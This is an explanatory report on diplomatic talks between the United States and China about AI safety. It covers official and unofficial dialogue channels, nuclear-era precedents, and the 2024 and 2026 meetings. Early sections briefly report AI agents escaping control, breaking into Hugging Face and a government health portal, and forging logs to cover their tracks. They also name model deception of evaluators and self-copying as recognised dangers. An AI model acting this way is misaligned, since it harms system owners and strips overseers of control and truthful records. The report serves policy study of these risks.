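# Technical AI safety talks between rival states and the political review of their conclusions

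## What technical AI safety talks between rival states are

Technical AI safety talks between rival states are meetings at which officials or experts from competing countries discuss how advanced AI systems can cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Topics include testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release, keeping an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on computers by itself) inside the systems its operators meant it to use, and warning a foreign government when an agent gets out. Scientists and engineers can often agree on such things, but presidents, ministries and legislatures decide whether their agreement takes effect, and they also weigh trade and military advantage. The United States and China matter most because their companies make the leading frontier models, as the most capable general-purpose AI models are called. Most experience with such talks, however,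 comes from older dealings over nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, China, North Korea and Iran.

The American and Chinese governments have held few official talks on AI. Their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. No further official round followed for two years. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to set up an intergovernmental dialogue (aisafetychina newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). Its first session took place in New York in September, and days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).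 The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting included this.

Four government bodies matter most for these talks:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models and develops methods for evaluating them.
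- The US Treasury leads the American side; Bessent told a House committee that he "manages the relationship with China on AI", as Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reported.
- China's foreign ministry announced the May 2026 agreement and answers American accusations in public.
- China's commerce ministry reports on the trade consultations, under which the September session took place, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

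### Why competitors would discuss safety at all

*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and forged logs to cover their tracks. Australia's government later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, the US broadcaster. An agent loose on the internet can cross borders, and if the target had been a Chinese hospital, China would have suffered the damage and its government would have had to work out whether the attack was deliberate. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, one of the Chinese experts whose views aisafetychina collected, warns that officials could misread a malfunction as an attack. So the country whose company lost control of the agent has a strong interest in being believed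 when it calls the event an accident, and that trust is hard to build during the incident.

The other shared danger is that people will misuse the models. A terrorist group that lacks the skill to make a pathogen or shut down a power grid might get help from a capable model, and it can choose whichever country's model has weaker safeguards. Strict American safeguards therefore do little to protect Americans from misuse of a lax Chinese model, and vice versa. Bessent said after the May summit that the talks would aim to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors.

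*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists four reasons rivals work together on strategic technology. The first is to manage risks that no country can manage alone. Second, a country that leads in a technology may share part of it because doing so makes that country safer. Third, rivals may want to reduce uncertainty about each other, as with the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Fourth, they may want to share costs, as on the International Space Station. Cost-sharing matters little in AI because companies on both sides pay for their own models, but the other three reasons apply.

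There is some evidence that both governments see the same dangers. Bessent wants the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, and he has named "uncontrollable agents" and non-state actors as candidates, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. In China, a national standards committee has published a safety framework that covers models deceiving their evaluators, breaking out of test environments and improving themselves, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The framework is guidance that binds no company. It is good evidence that Chinese specialists recognise the problem, but much weaker evidence of what their government would do about it.

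Another, less comfortable motive for the talks is to learn about the rival. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials say that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read the article too and learn of this motive.

### What each side fears from talking

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in cooperating with a rival on AI safety. The work may make everyone's models more capable, since some safety methods also improve performance. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Joint work may also help the rival more than it helps the leading country. It may expose secrets, especially in tests of whether a model can assist with biological or nuclear weapons, because the testers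 need to know which information is dangerous. Finally, it may let a hostile participant commit sabotage, for instance by planting a backdoor in software the two sides build together.

American officials worry most about losing their lead in AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. That month, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, often to copy its abilities cheaply. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that China called the accusation groundless. An American official who believes the accusation will wonder what Chinese engineers might do with a detailed account of how American laboratories test and protect their models.

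Chinese officials and scholars fear that safety will become a reason to hold China back. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States alone defines. When American technology leaders called for slower AI development, the foreign ministry dismissed the call as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls, the legal limits on selling technology such as AI chips abroad, were not on the agenda for the September AI discussion. Leaving them out made the meeting easier to hold but did not address China's largest complaint. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Global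 Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that two Chinese ministries objected.

### Official, mixed and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks into tracks by who takes part. Track One means official talks between governments, whose participants speak for their states. The meeting in New York on 20 September 2026 between Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng was Track One.

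Track 1.5 talks mix officials, attending in a private capacity, with outside experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, cites a dialogue between Americans and Chinese on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019 and included serving and retired officials and military officers, as well as researchers. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), the format is attractive because officials can go beyond their government's talking points and try out ideas without fear that their remarks will become public.

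Track Two talks are unofficial talks between experts and former officials, and they bind no government. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track Two dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part, argues that the dialogue is useful because it lets participants explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability".

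The labels fit some meetings better than others. NTI (2026) describes a Track Two dialogue on nuclear security in July 2026 that China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center co-hosted at a centre it operates. The dialogue was unofficial in the sense that nobody there could commit China to anything, but that label is a poor guide to how independent the Chinese participants were.

### Exchange and negotiation

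In a technical exchange, the two sides share methods, data or findings, and neither gives anything up in return. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues note that this was possible because both countries gained from preventing an accidental launch and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. An exchange need not benefit both sides equally. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that when American and Chinese scientists began to cooperate on nuclear science and safety after the political opening of the 1970s, the United States was far ahead and China was eager to learn.

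In a negotiation, each side accepts a commitment on condition that the other does too. In the trade half of the current US-China talks, for example, the two governments are working out tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and neither would cut alone.

Two plans that Bessent described in a speech on 10 November 2026 are harder to classify. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, and he said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Both plans involve only passing information, but they differ in whether one government would continue if the other stopped. An American agency that explains how it tests models for hacking ability loses little if Chinese engineers offer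 nothing back, provided it has chosen the methods carefully, and it may gain, since better-tested Chinese models are less likely to hurt Americans. Sharing test methods is therefore an exchange. A government that reports an escaped agent from one of its own companies, however, admits a failure and may reveal a weakness. It is unlikely to keep doing so unless the other government does the same, so the promise to send alerts belongs with negotiation, even though neither side gives up a weapon or a tariff.

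Either government can turn technical talks into a negotiation by attaching a condition. Cai asks for reciprocity in both incident reporting and model-evaluation methods. If Chinese officials shared testing methods only in return for American incident reports, the whole exchange would be a negotiation, and the engineers would need bargaining authority they do not have.

### What experts conclude and what leaders do with it

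A joint technical conclusion is a finding that experts from both sides sign or endorse together. In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Soviet and Western blocs agreed in Geneva on a report describing a worldwide network of monitoring posts that could detect violations of a nuclear test ban. The value of such a document depends on how free its signatories were to refuse.

That freedom is limited in a closed state, where experts cannot freely contradict their government and outsiders can seldom check the state's claims. The Soviet Union was a closed state. After anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet physicians told American colleagues that tainted meat was to blame, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. China is also a closed state, though less so than the Soviet Union was. For example, Zhao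 Hai, a scholar at a Chinese state academy, publicly called for the official AI dialogue to resume in January 2026, four months before his government agreed to it.

In political review, leaders, ministries or legislatures accept, change or reject what experts agreed. Edelman gives an example from his years with a United Nations group of governmental experts on cybersecurity. The experts worked out common understandings, and governments could then adopt some of them or "choose to walk away".

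An override is a decision by political leaders to reject, abandon, suspend or ignore a joint technical conclusion or an agreed exchange. There are five kinds, which should be judged differently.

An agreement rejected at political review does not take effect. In October 1999 the US Senate voted down the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, although scientists from many countries, including the Soviet Union, had spent two decades working out how to use seismology to monitor such a ban.

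A later withdrawal ends an arrangement that is already working. Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits.

An unrelated dispute can stop technical talks even when nothing is wrong with the work. China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. Nuclear security is a looser example because no single dispute was responsible. The two countries jointly opened a training centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but NTI reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject, and only unofficial dialogue continues.

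Non-use of an agreed mechanism is hard to detect because nobody announces it. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. An outsider can rarely tell whether the other side is refusing to answer or is just confused. The AI talks may already be an example of non-use. Bucknall and colleagues wrote that the governments planned further rounds after Geneva in 2024, but none took place until 2026.

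A government may be justified in changing its position because the technical facts changed, but from outside the change can look like any of these. In January 1959 American negotiators told the Soviet side that new underground explosions had shown small tests to be harder to identify than the Geneva experts had assumed. Soviet negotiators suspected a pretext and at first refused to reopen the question. The suspicion was reasonable, since a government that wants to escape an agreement will look for a new finding to cite. Other governments can distinguish an honest revision from an excuse by checking whether the government releases its data, whether the data support the size of the change it asks for, and whether it offers to send the experts back to work. Governments that reach joint findings about AI should expect to have to make this distinction often, because a conclusion about how to test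 or contain one generation of models may be wrong for the next.

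## Choosing an official, mixed or unofficial channel

Before experts can reach or revise a joint conclusion, someone has to decide who will meet and in what capacity. Only official talks, known as Track One, can commit a government, but the ministers and diplomats who take part are often the least free to speak and the least able to follow a technical argument. Scientists and retired officials meeting unofficially can discuss at length how to test a model, but they cannot promise that the tests will be done.

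### What each channel can do

Official talks produce commitments, and they also give laboratories permission to talk to their foreign counterparts. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, as saying in October 2026 that even a limited official dialogue provides a "green light from the top in China". A Chinese laboratory that would hesitate to discuss its safety tests with Americans can do so more easily once Xi has endorsed the subject.

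Official talks on AI are weaker on expertise. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that in both capitals the people who know most about testing models often have no power to make decisions, while those with power cannot evaluate a frontier model. In Washington, nine agencies and offices each have part of the job, and none is clearly in charge. A minister can therefore agree to share testing methods without knowing what that involves or which colleague would do it.

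Track 1.5 talks bring officials and non-officials together. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that one such dialogue between China and the United States, begun in 2023, met for the third time in Beijing on 25 August 2026. The participants included Chinese agencies, local authorities and think tanks, and the Asia Society on the American side. AI shared the agenda with trade and political trust, which leaves little time for engineering. But the meeting came less than four weeks before the official session in New York, early enough for officials to hear objections to an idea before proposing it.

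People speak more freely when they don't have to agree on anything. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, attended several Track Two discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Sacks describes them as more candid because nobody feels pressure to produce a public consensus. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, a former senior US official gives an alarming example of candour, a discussion of acceptable error rates in which a Chinese official proposed a 75 per cent safety level. When the Americans objected to a one-in-four risk of an accident, he asked whether the cost was one dead American. He may have been joking, but either way the exchange is hard to imagine in a formal session.

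Deniability lets a government find out whether an offer would succeed before making it. China cut off military talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, when Sarah Beran was the top China official on the US National Security Council. Beran told KPBS that the Americans used Track Two dialogues to float ideas about the level and topics of renewed military talks, then negotiated them through formal channels. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks in November 2023. If Beijing had rejected the ideas, the White House could have said it had never proposed anything.

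Unofficial groups have more time than officials. Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that officials cannot sit through "100-hour dialogues" or write a 50-page study of every element of a problem. Unofficial groups can also collect data, as American and Soviet seismologists did near the Soviet nuclear test site in 1986.

The fastest channel depends on whether officials are talking. After the official session in September 2026, the two governments planned the next for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), while the unofficial Brookings-Tsinghua group took about five years to hold nine meetings. But during the two-year gap in official AI talks, a retired general who still knew people in the Pentagon was the quicker route to decision-makers.

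A government should choose Track One (official) when it wants a commitment or needs something only a state can do, such as answering a warning at night. Track 1.5 (mixed) is useful when officials have a rough proposal and want engineers and foreign officials to criticise it. Track Two (unofficial) is best for questions nobody has yet defined properly, for subjects an official cannot safely raise, and for periods when official contact has stopped. The channels should usually run side by side.

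The choice also depends on what a government thinks will change the other side's behaviour. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on AI safety and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. If McGuire is right, Track Two cannot win concessions, because the professors and retired generals who take part cannot tighten or lift those controls. Xiao Qian, whose centre at Tsinghua runs the dialogue with Brookings, agrees that the main obstacle is political rather than technical, since experts already discuss many of these problems unofficially. But in a September 2026 article on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), she asks governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions before they talk. Neither view fully explains the events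 of November 2026, when the presidents met in Shenzhen despite new American chip restrictions.

### When a third country should host

Meeting in a third country avoids the question of which side travels to the other. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, suggests Singapore or Switzerland, which are on fairly good terms with both the United States and China. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have met regularly in what Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* calls neutral countries, and their ninth meeting was in Munich. Germany is an American ally, so "neutral" here can mean only that the meeting was in neither team's country.

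Meeting in a third country makes most sense when relations are bad, when the subject is military, or when scientists on one side may not get a visa or their employer's permission to visit the other. The disadvantage is that the participants are far from the people who need to hear the results. The Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy, run by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York and the China-U.S. Green Fund, met in Washington in October 2024 and in Beijing in October 2025. When a meeting is held in one of the two capitals, visiting delegates can call on the other government's officials the next morning.

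Guest and colleagues also recommend inviting people from other countries, even when the aim is to improve safety in the United States and China. With a Canadian and a Briton in the discussion, participants are less likely to treat each point as a gain for one side. However, a larger group finds it harder to discuss anything secret or awkward between the two main powers.

### How to run a Track Two dialogue

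Most of these dialogues start with two conveners, one in each country, because each has to vouch for the meeting at home. Tsinghua can obtain approvals in Beijing that Brookings cannot, and Brookings can get its participants a meeting with officials in Washington.

The conveners then need a funder that neither government distrusts. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, paid for the Brookings-Tsinghua meetings. Guest and colleagues advise seeking non-partisan funders so that the dialogue does not look biased towards either country. Government funding would also make it harder for a ministry to disown the meeting.

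Choosing participants is harder. Guest and colleagues want people who will engage constructively, most of them with a technical background in AI. They also see a trade-off in how many people to replace each time, since newcomers widen the network while regulars build stronger trust. Conveners have tended to invite foreign policy and military experts. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, found fewer academic scientists, company representatives and specialists in fields such as biosecurity among the participants. Such a group can discuss whether to test models for their ability to help make bioweapons, but may include nobody who has run such a test.

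Delegate lists can also show how loosely people use the labels. In October 2024 Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US Director of National Intelligence, led the American side of the digital economy dialogue. The Chinese delegation included a director from Beijing's municipal economy and information technology bureau, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2024). On a strict definition, a serving official's presence makes this "Track II" dialogue Track 1.5.

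The conveners then set a rule on quotation. Under the Chatham House Rule, which Guest and colleagues suggest, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Some organisers also hide the attendance list, although outsiders may then doubt that serious people were present. The digital economy group keeps its discussions off the record but publishes every participant's name.

Guest and colleagues recommend an agenda focused narrowly on catastrophic accidents, with rules about which technical details to withhold. They would rather avoid military uses of AI, because people tend to see national security as a contest. This advice suits a meeting of machine-learning researchers, but it would have been wrong for the American and Chinese group that met in Thailand, whose members came to discuss weapons and made progress once they became specific.

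That group began with definitions. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who joined around 2020, told DefenseScoop that the two sides talked past each other about autonomous weapons until they wrote down their definitions. The Americans might write "system" where the Chinese wrote "platform". The group then worked through scenarios, including one in which an algorithm fault causes a weapon belonging to one of two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, to kill the other's pilot. The players soon saw that nobody would believe a fault was to blame unless the weapon's owner had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness. According to the former senior official, this persuaded the Chinese participants to move beyond general principles, though that is an American's account of what the Chinese learned.

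Participants don't have to hide their disagreements in a joint text. The digital economy group's 2024 agreement gives a Chinese account and an American account of recent trade restrictions before listing recommendations that both delegations accept. Brookings and Tsinghua chose to write a glossary. For their first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", they compared the definitions that their governments' agencies had published, instead of looking for the weakest wording both teams could accept. Officials can use such a glossary without endorsing anyone's opinion. A long list of recommendations is easier to write, but officials can ignore it much more easily.

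Finally, the participants brief their governments, preferably both before and after the meeting. Guest and colleagues warn organisers that officials who learn of a dialogue late may treat it as an unauthorised attempt to make foreign policy. The American team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices before going to Thailand in May 2024 and planned to report back afterwards. Much of the briefing is informal. One participant described a debriefing with old colleagues "over a beer" and could only hope that the Chinese did something similar. The former senior official assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to gather intelligence on the Americans, but did not mind, because a report sent through Chinese intelligence would reach Beijing faster.

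### The AI dialogues so far

By early 2024 the members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight, and that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings says that the teams worked discreetly, in part to help their governments gain the confidence to talk directly. The teams were more public by July 2026, when Edelman and Xiao Qian described the work together at a United Nations conference in Geneva.

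Scientists lead the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, started the series in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Yaqin. The dialogues have taken place five times, first at Ditchley Park near Oxford, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024, in Shanghai in 2025 and in London in 2026.

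IDAIS participants produce short public statements. The Beijing group proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, and compared the task to Cold War cooperation that "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe", as Silicon UK reported. In Venice, participants including Geoffrey Hinton and the Tsinghua governance scholar Xue Lan focused on enforcing those lines. They asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The London declaration concerned loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems. The signatures are valuable because the signatories build and study these systems in both countries, but most have no duty to pass the text to anyone in government.

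The Thailand meeting took place in the same month as the official talks in Geneva and was part of a series that had taken up AI in about 2018. The group's American members hoped to finish draft standards for testing and evaluating military AI. One part dealt with accidents. Neither country would let the other investigate a crash involving its own weapon, so the group was drafting rules for a national investigation that a foreign government could trust, including a commitment to keep the weapon out of service until engineers had fixed the fault. The group planned to discuss AI and chemical or biological weapons next.

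Counts of such dialogues depend on how they are defined. Concordia AI counted eight between 2022 and May 2024, but that figure covers all Western countries, includes both Track 1.5 and Track Two, and leaves out dialogues in which AI was only one of several topics. It also counts a series of meetings as one dialogue, so IDAIS appears once although it had already met twice. Only two of the eight dealt mainly with frontier AI safety. Concordia AI put the number of US-China dialogues on all subjects at more than 40. A higher count from a later year may therefore reflect new dialogues or just a broader definition.

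No standing AI safety series between India and Pakistan, or between the United States and Russia, has a public record like that of IDAIS. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute gathered Indian and Pakistani specialists in Colombo in 2019 to discuss AI and nuclear risk, but that was a workshop rather than a continuing dialogue. Organisers often keep Track Two meetings private, so the lack of a public record is only weak evidence that no such series exists.

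### How unofficial ideas reach governments

Ronald Fisher, a social psychologist who studies unofficial diplomacy, uses "transfer" to mean the movement of ideas and changed attitudes from unofficial meetings into official decisions and the wider society. Dalia Dassa Kaye divides this process into stages in *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a study of dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia. Participants first change their own views, then adapt the new ideas to what people at home might accept, and finally carry them to officials. Warm remarks from participants at the end of a meeting are evidence of the first stage only.

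Esra Cuhadar's 2009 comparison of Israeli-Palestinian dialogues on water and on Jerusalem follows each subject separately into the official negotiations. The same group may influence policy on one subject and have no effect on another. In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015), Peter Jones, a former Canadian official who has run dialogues between Indians and Pakistanis, discusses whom to invite. People close to power can deliver a message, but they are the least free to depart from the official line.

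The order of events does not show that an idea passed from a dialogue into policy. In October 2024 the digital economy dialogue recommended that China consider establishing an AI safety institute, and within months a group of leading Chinese experts had launched one, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association to years of work by well-connected Chinese figures, including Yao, Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. If foreign contacts influenced its creation, they probably did so through people such as Yao and Xue, who had been at IDAIS in Venice in September 2024, rather than through the digital economy agreement. The phrase "red lines" was also in official use before IDAIS adopted it. China's premier, Li Qiang, spoke at Davos in January 2024 of red lines that AI must not cross, two months before the IDAIS scientists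 published theirs in Beijing.

### The Pugwash scientists and the ABM Treaty

The strongest historical case for transfer concerns missile defence. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to defend no more than two sites against the other's long-range missiles. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more to get through, and in a crisis it might fear that it could no longer retaliate. Counterintuitively, each country was therefore safer if the other could be sure of retaliating.

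In the 1960s, Soviet leaders did not think that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Premier Alexei Kosygin told reporters in London in February 1967 that systems which prevent an attack do not cause an arms race, and that June he resisted when American leaders argued the opposite at Glassboro, New Jersey. Soviet scientists had been hearing the American argument since 1964, when the physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann made it in Udaipur, India, at a meeting of the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both blocs. Americans returned to the subject with senior members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in a smaller series of meetings organised by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty and known as the Doty group.

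In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that these contacts helped change Soviet policy. The Soviet political system was part of the reason. Few outsiders could reach the leadership, but an academician who did could help change policy quickly because no legislature or press stood in the way. American scientists could easily reach Congress and the newspapers, but then had to persuade many people.

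The scientists probably did not cause the treaty by themselves. The missile defence system around Moscow was expensive and of doubtful value. In August 1969 the US Senate came within one vote of stopping an American system, and its survival gave Soviet leaders a reason to want a limit. American officials had also made the scientists' argument to them directly. The scientists seem to have given Soviet leaders, who trusted them, a respectable reason to abandon a position that had become disadvantageous. The treaty came eight years after Udaipur.

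The case is persuasive because Evangelista showed that Soviet leaders had rejected the idea, that Soviet scientists heard it abroad, and that some of those scientists had access to the leadership. The same tests can be applied to AI.

### Did unofficial talks produce the 2024 nuclear statement?

Biden and Xi reached an agreement on decisions to use nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024. Shanahan told KPBS that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". An anonymous participant in the Thailand talks had earlier made a more limited claim to DefenseScoop. The participant said that without Track Two, AI would probably not have been among the summit results in November 2023, because officials first had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject.

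The timing supports Shanahan. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reached almost the same understanding by early 2024, and theirs too covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not everything AI might do in a nuclear command system. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua CISS, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so a broader promise would have been much harder to obtain.

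But the American position predated the joint statement and did not depend on the dialogue. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. Track Two could have changed only the Chinese side, and the US government was making the same request to Beijing. Concordia AI's newsletter, aisafetychina, credits the official Geneva talks of May 2024 with producing the agreement. Hass calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda, which weakens that account. Still, the governments had other official contacts that year, including a visit to Beijing by Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan.

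The promise also required little concession from China. Kosygin had to give up a policy he had defended in public, whereas no Chinese leader had argued for letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. Beijing may have held back for reasons of bargaining or prestige, which a shared understanding among experts would do little to change.

The unofficial talks came first and probably made the nuclear statement easier to write, but the claim that it was "only possible" because of them is too strong. Beran's account of the military talks is better evidence that ideas carried over, because Beran was the official who used them. Comparable evidence for the nuclear statement would be a Chinese official's account of who brought the proposal to the leadership and why the leaders accepted it. Until someone gives that account, the statement isn't proof that Track Two works.

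### Objections to unofficial talks

Many officials doubt that people without power can achieve much. Scott Kennedy, who has taken part in dialogues run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told KPBS that Track Two can buy time and prepare the ground, but that it needs some support from both governments and cannot make up for a lack of leadership. Some participants find the Trump administration less engaged than its predecessors. Edelman argued on the Brookings podcast that Track Two never has more access than Track One and should justify itself by supplying better ideas. That answers the charge that Track Two is pretentious, but better ideas don't help if nobody in government reads them.

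Critics also point out that the Chinese participants are closer to the state than the Americans are. Guest and colleagues expect this and warn that it may limit what Chinese participants can say. They note that Soviet scientists at Pugwash were also closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. But this closeness also gives a dialogue its best chance of influence, since Fu Ying can reach people in Beijing whom an independent critic could not. So when Chinese participants agree to something, the Americans get useful information about what Beijing may tolerate, but not an independent scientific opinion. Edelman describes the basis of the dialogue as mutual interest and does not ask for trust. Mutual interest is enough for exploring ideas, but not for believing a claim about the safety of a particular model.

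The most damaging complaint about the talks is that they exist for their own sake. Chinese participants hear it too. Tsinghua CISS's May 2026 podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* included a segment on whether Track II is "merely talking". There was some evidence for the complaint in 2024, when the digital economy group repeated a recommendation from earlier years that both governments define what they mean by "national security" restrictions. The group also urged them to continue their official AI talks, which then lapsed until 2026.

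Hass answers that progress is "very jagged": some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then a dialogue becomes much more productive. Seven years of experience, and the eight years between Udaipur and the ABM Treaty, give this some support, but the organisers of a useless dialogue could say the same thing indefinitely. Funders can ask for evidence that is easier to check, such as whether an official has requested a draft or used a definition from the glossary. The Thailand group's proposal on accidents would make a good test, because funders could check whether a defence ministry has adopted a rule that grounds a faulty weapon until engineers have repaired it.

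## Setting the mandate and choosing the delegation

Governments that have chosen an official channel must then give their delegations mandates, which set out what delegates may discuss, promise and sign. The two mandates must be compatible but need not be identical. If one team comes to compare ways of testing AI models and the other comes to complain about sanctions, both can follow their instructions exactly and achieve nothing.

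### What to settle before the meeting

The two sides should agree early on whether they are holding an exchange or a negotiation. American engineers who know how to test whether a model can find unknown flaws in banking software should explain the method freely in an exchange, but in a negotiation they should withhold it until the other side offers something in return. An engineer who doesn't know which kind of meeting it is will reveal too much or say nothing.

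The organisers also need to list the subjects the talks will cover and those they will leave out. Exclusions cause more trouble, because the subject one side refuses to discuss is often the other side's main complaint. Chinese officials are unlikely to discuss AI for two days without mentioning American chip controls. The organisers can give them time for that at the start and keep the engineers' sessions for testing.

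A delegation must include someone with the authority to answer questions about what its government would do. A Chinese official may ask whether Washington would stop the release of a model that failed the banking test. An engineer from CAISI, the US government's model-testing centre, can explain the test but can't answer that question, because CAISI does not control releases. Company employees know their own models best, but they can't speak for a state either.

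Delegates should know whether they are working towards a joint statement, a list of agreed terms or no text at all. Without a joint text, each government writes its own summary, and its citizens learn mostly what it wants them to hear. Each government should also name the office that will receive the delegation's report and the date by which that office will reply, so that the report does not go unanswered.

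### The Geneva talks of May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their experts should discuss the risks of AI, and the two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, according to the ministry's summary (translated in Geopolitechs, 2024). Yang brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

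The Americans had publicly limited their mandate. Before the meeting, an official told reporters that its purpose was to exchange views on technical risks, that Washington was not seeking a joint statement or joint research, and that its technology controls were "not up for negotiation" (Breaking Defense, *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’*, 2024). China seems to have had a broader purpose. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares China's approach to the earlier climate talks, in which officials discussed a technical subject partly to stabilize the overall relationship.

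The two governments published separate summaries. In the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had protested against American restrictions on China's AI sector. Both governments called the talks constructive. According to the Chinese summary, both sides also recognised that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, but the American summary omits even this modest agreement.

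Many analysts blame the choice of delegates. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give a similar account in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, and add that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which neither government's summary mentions.

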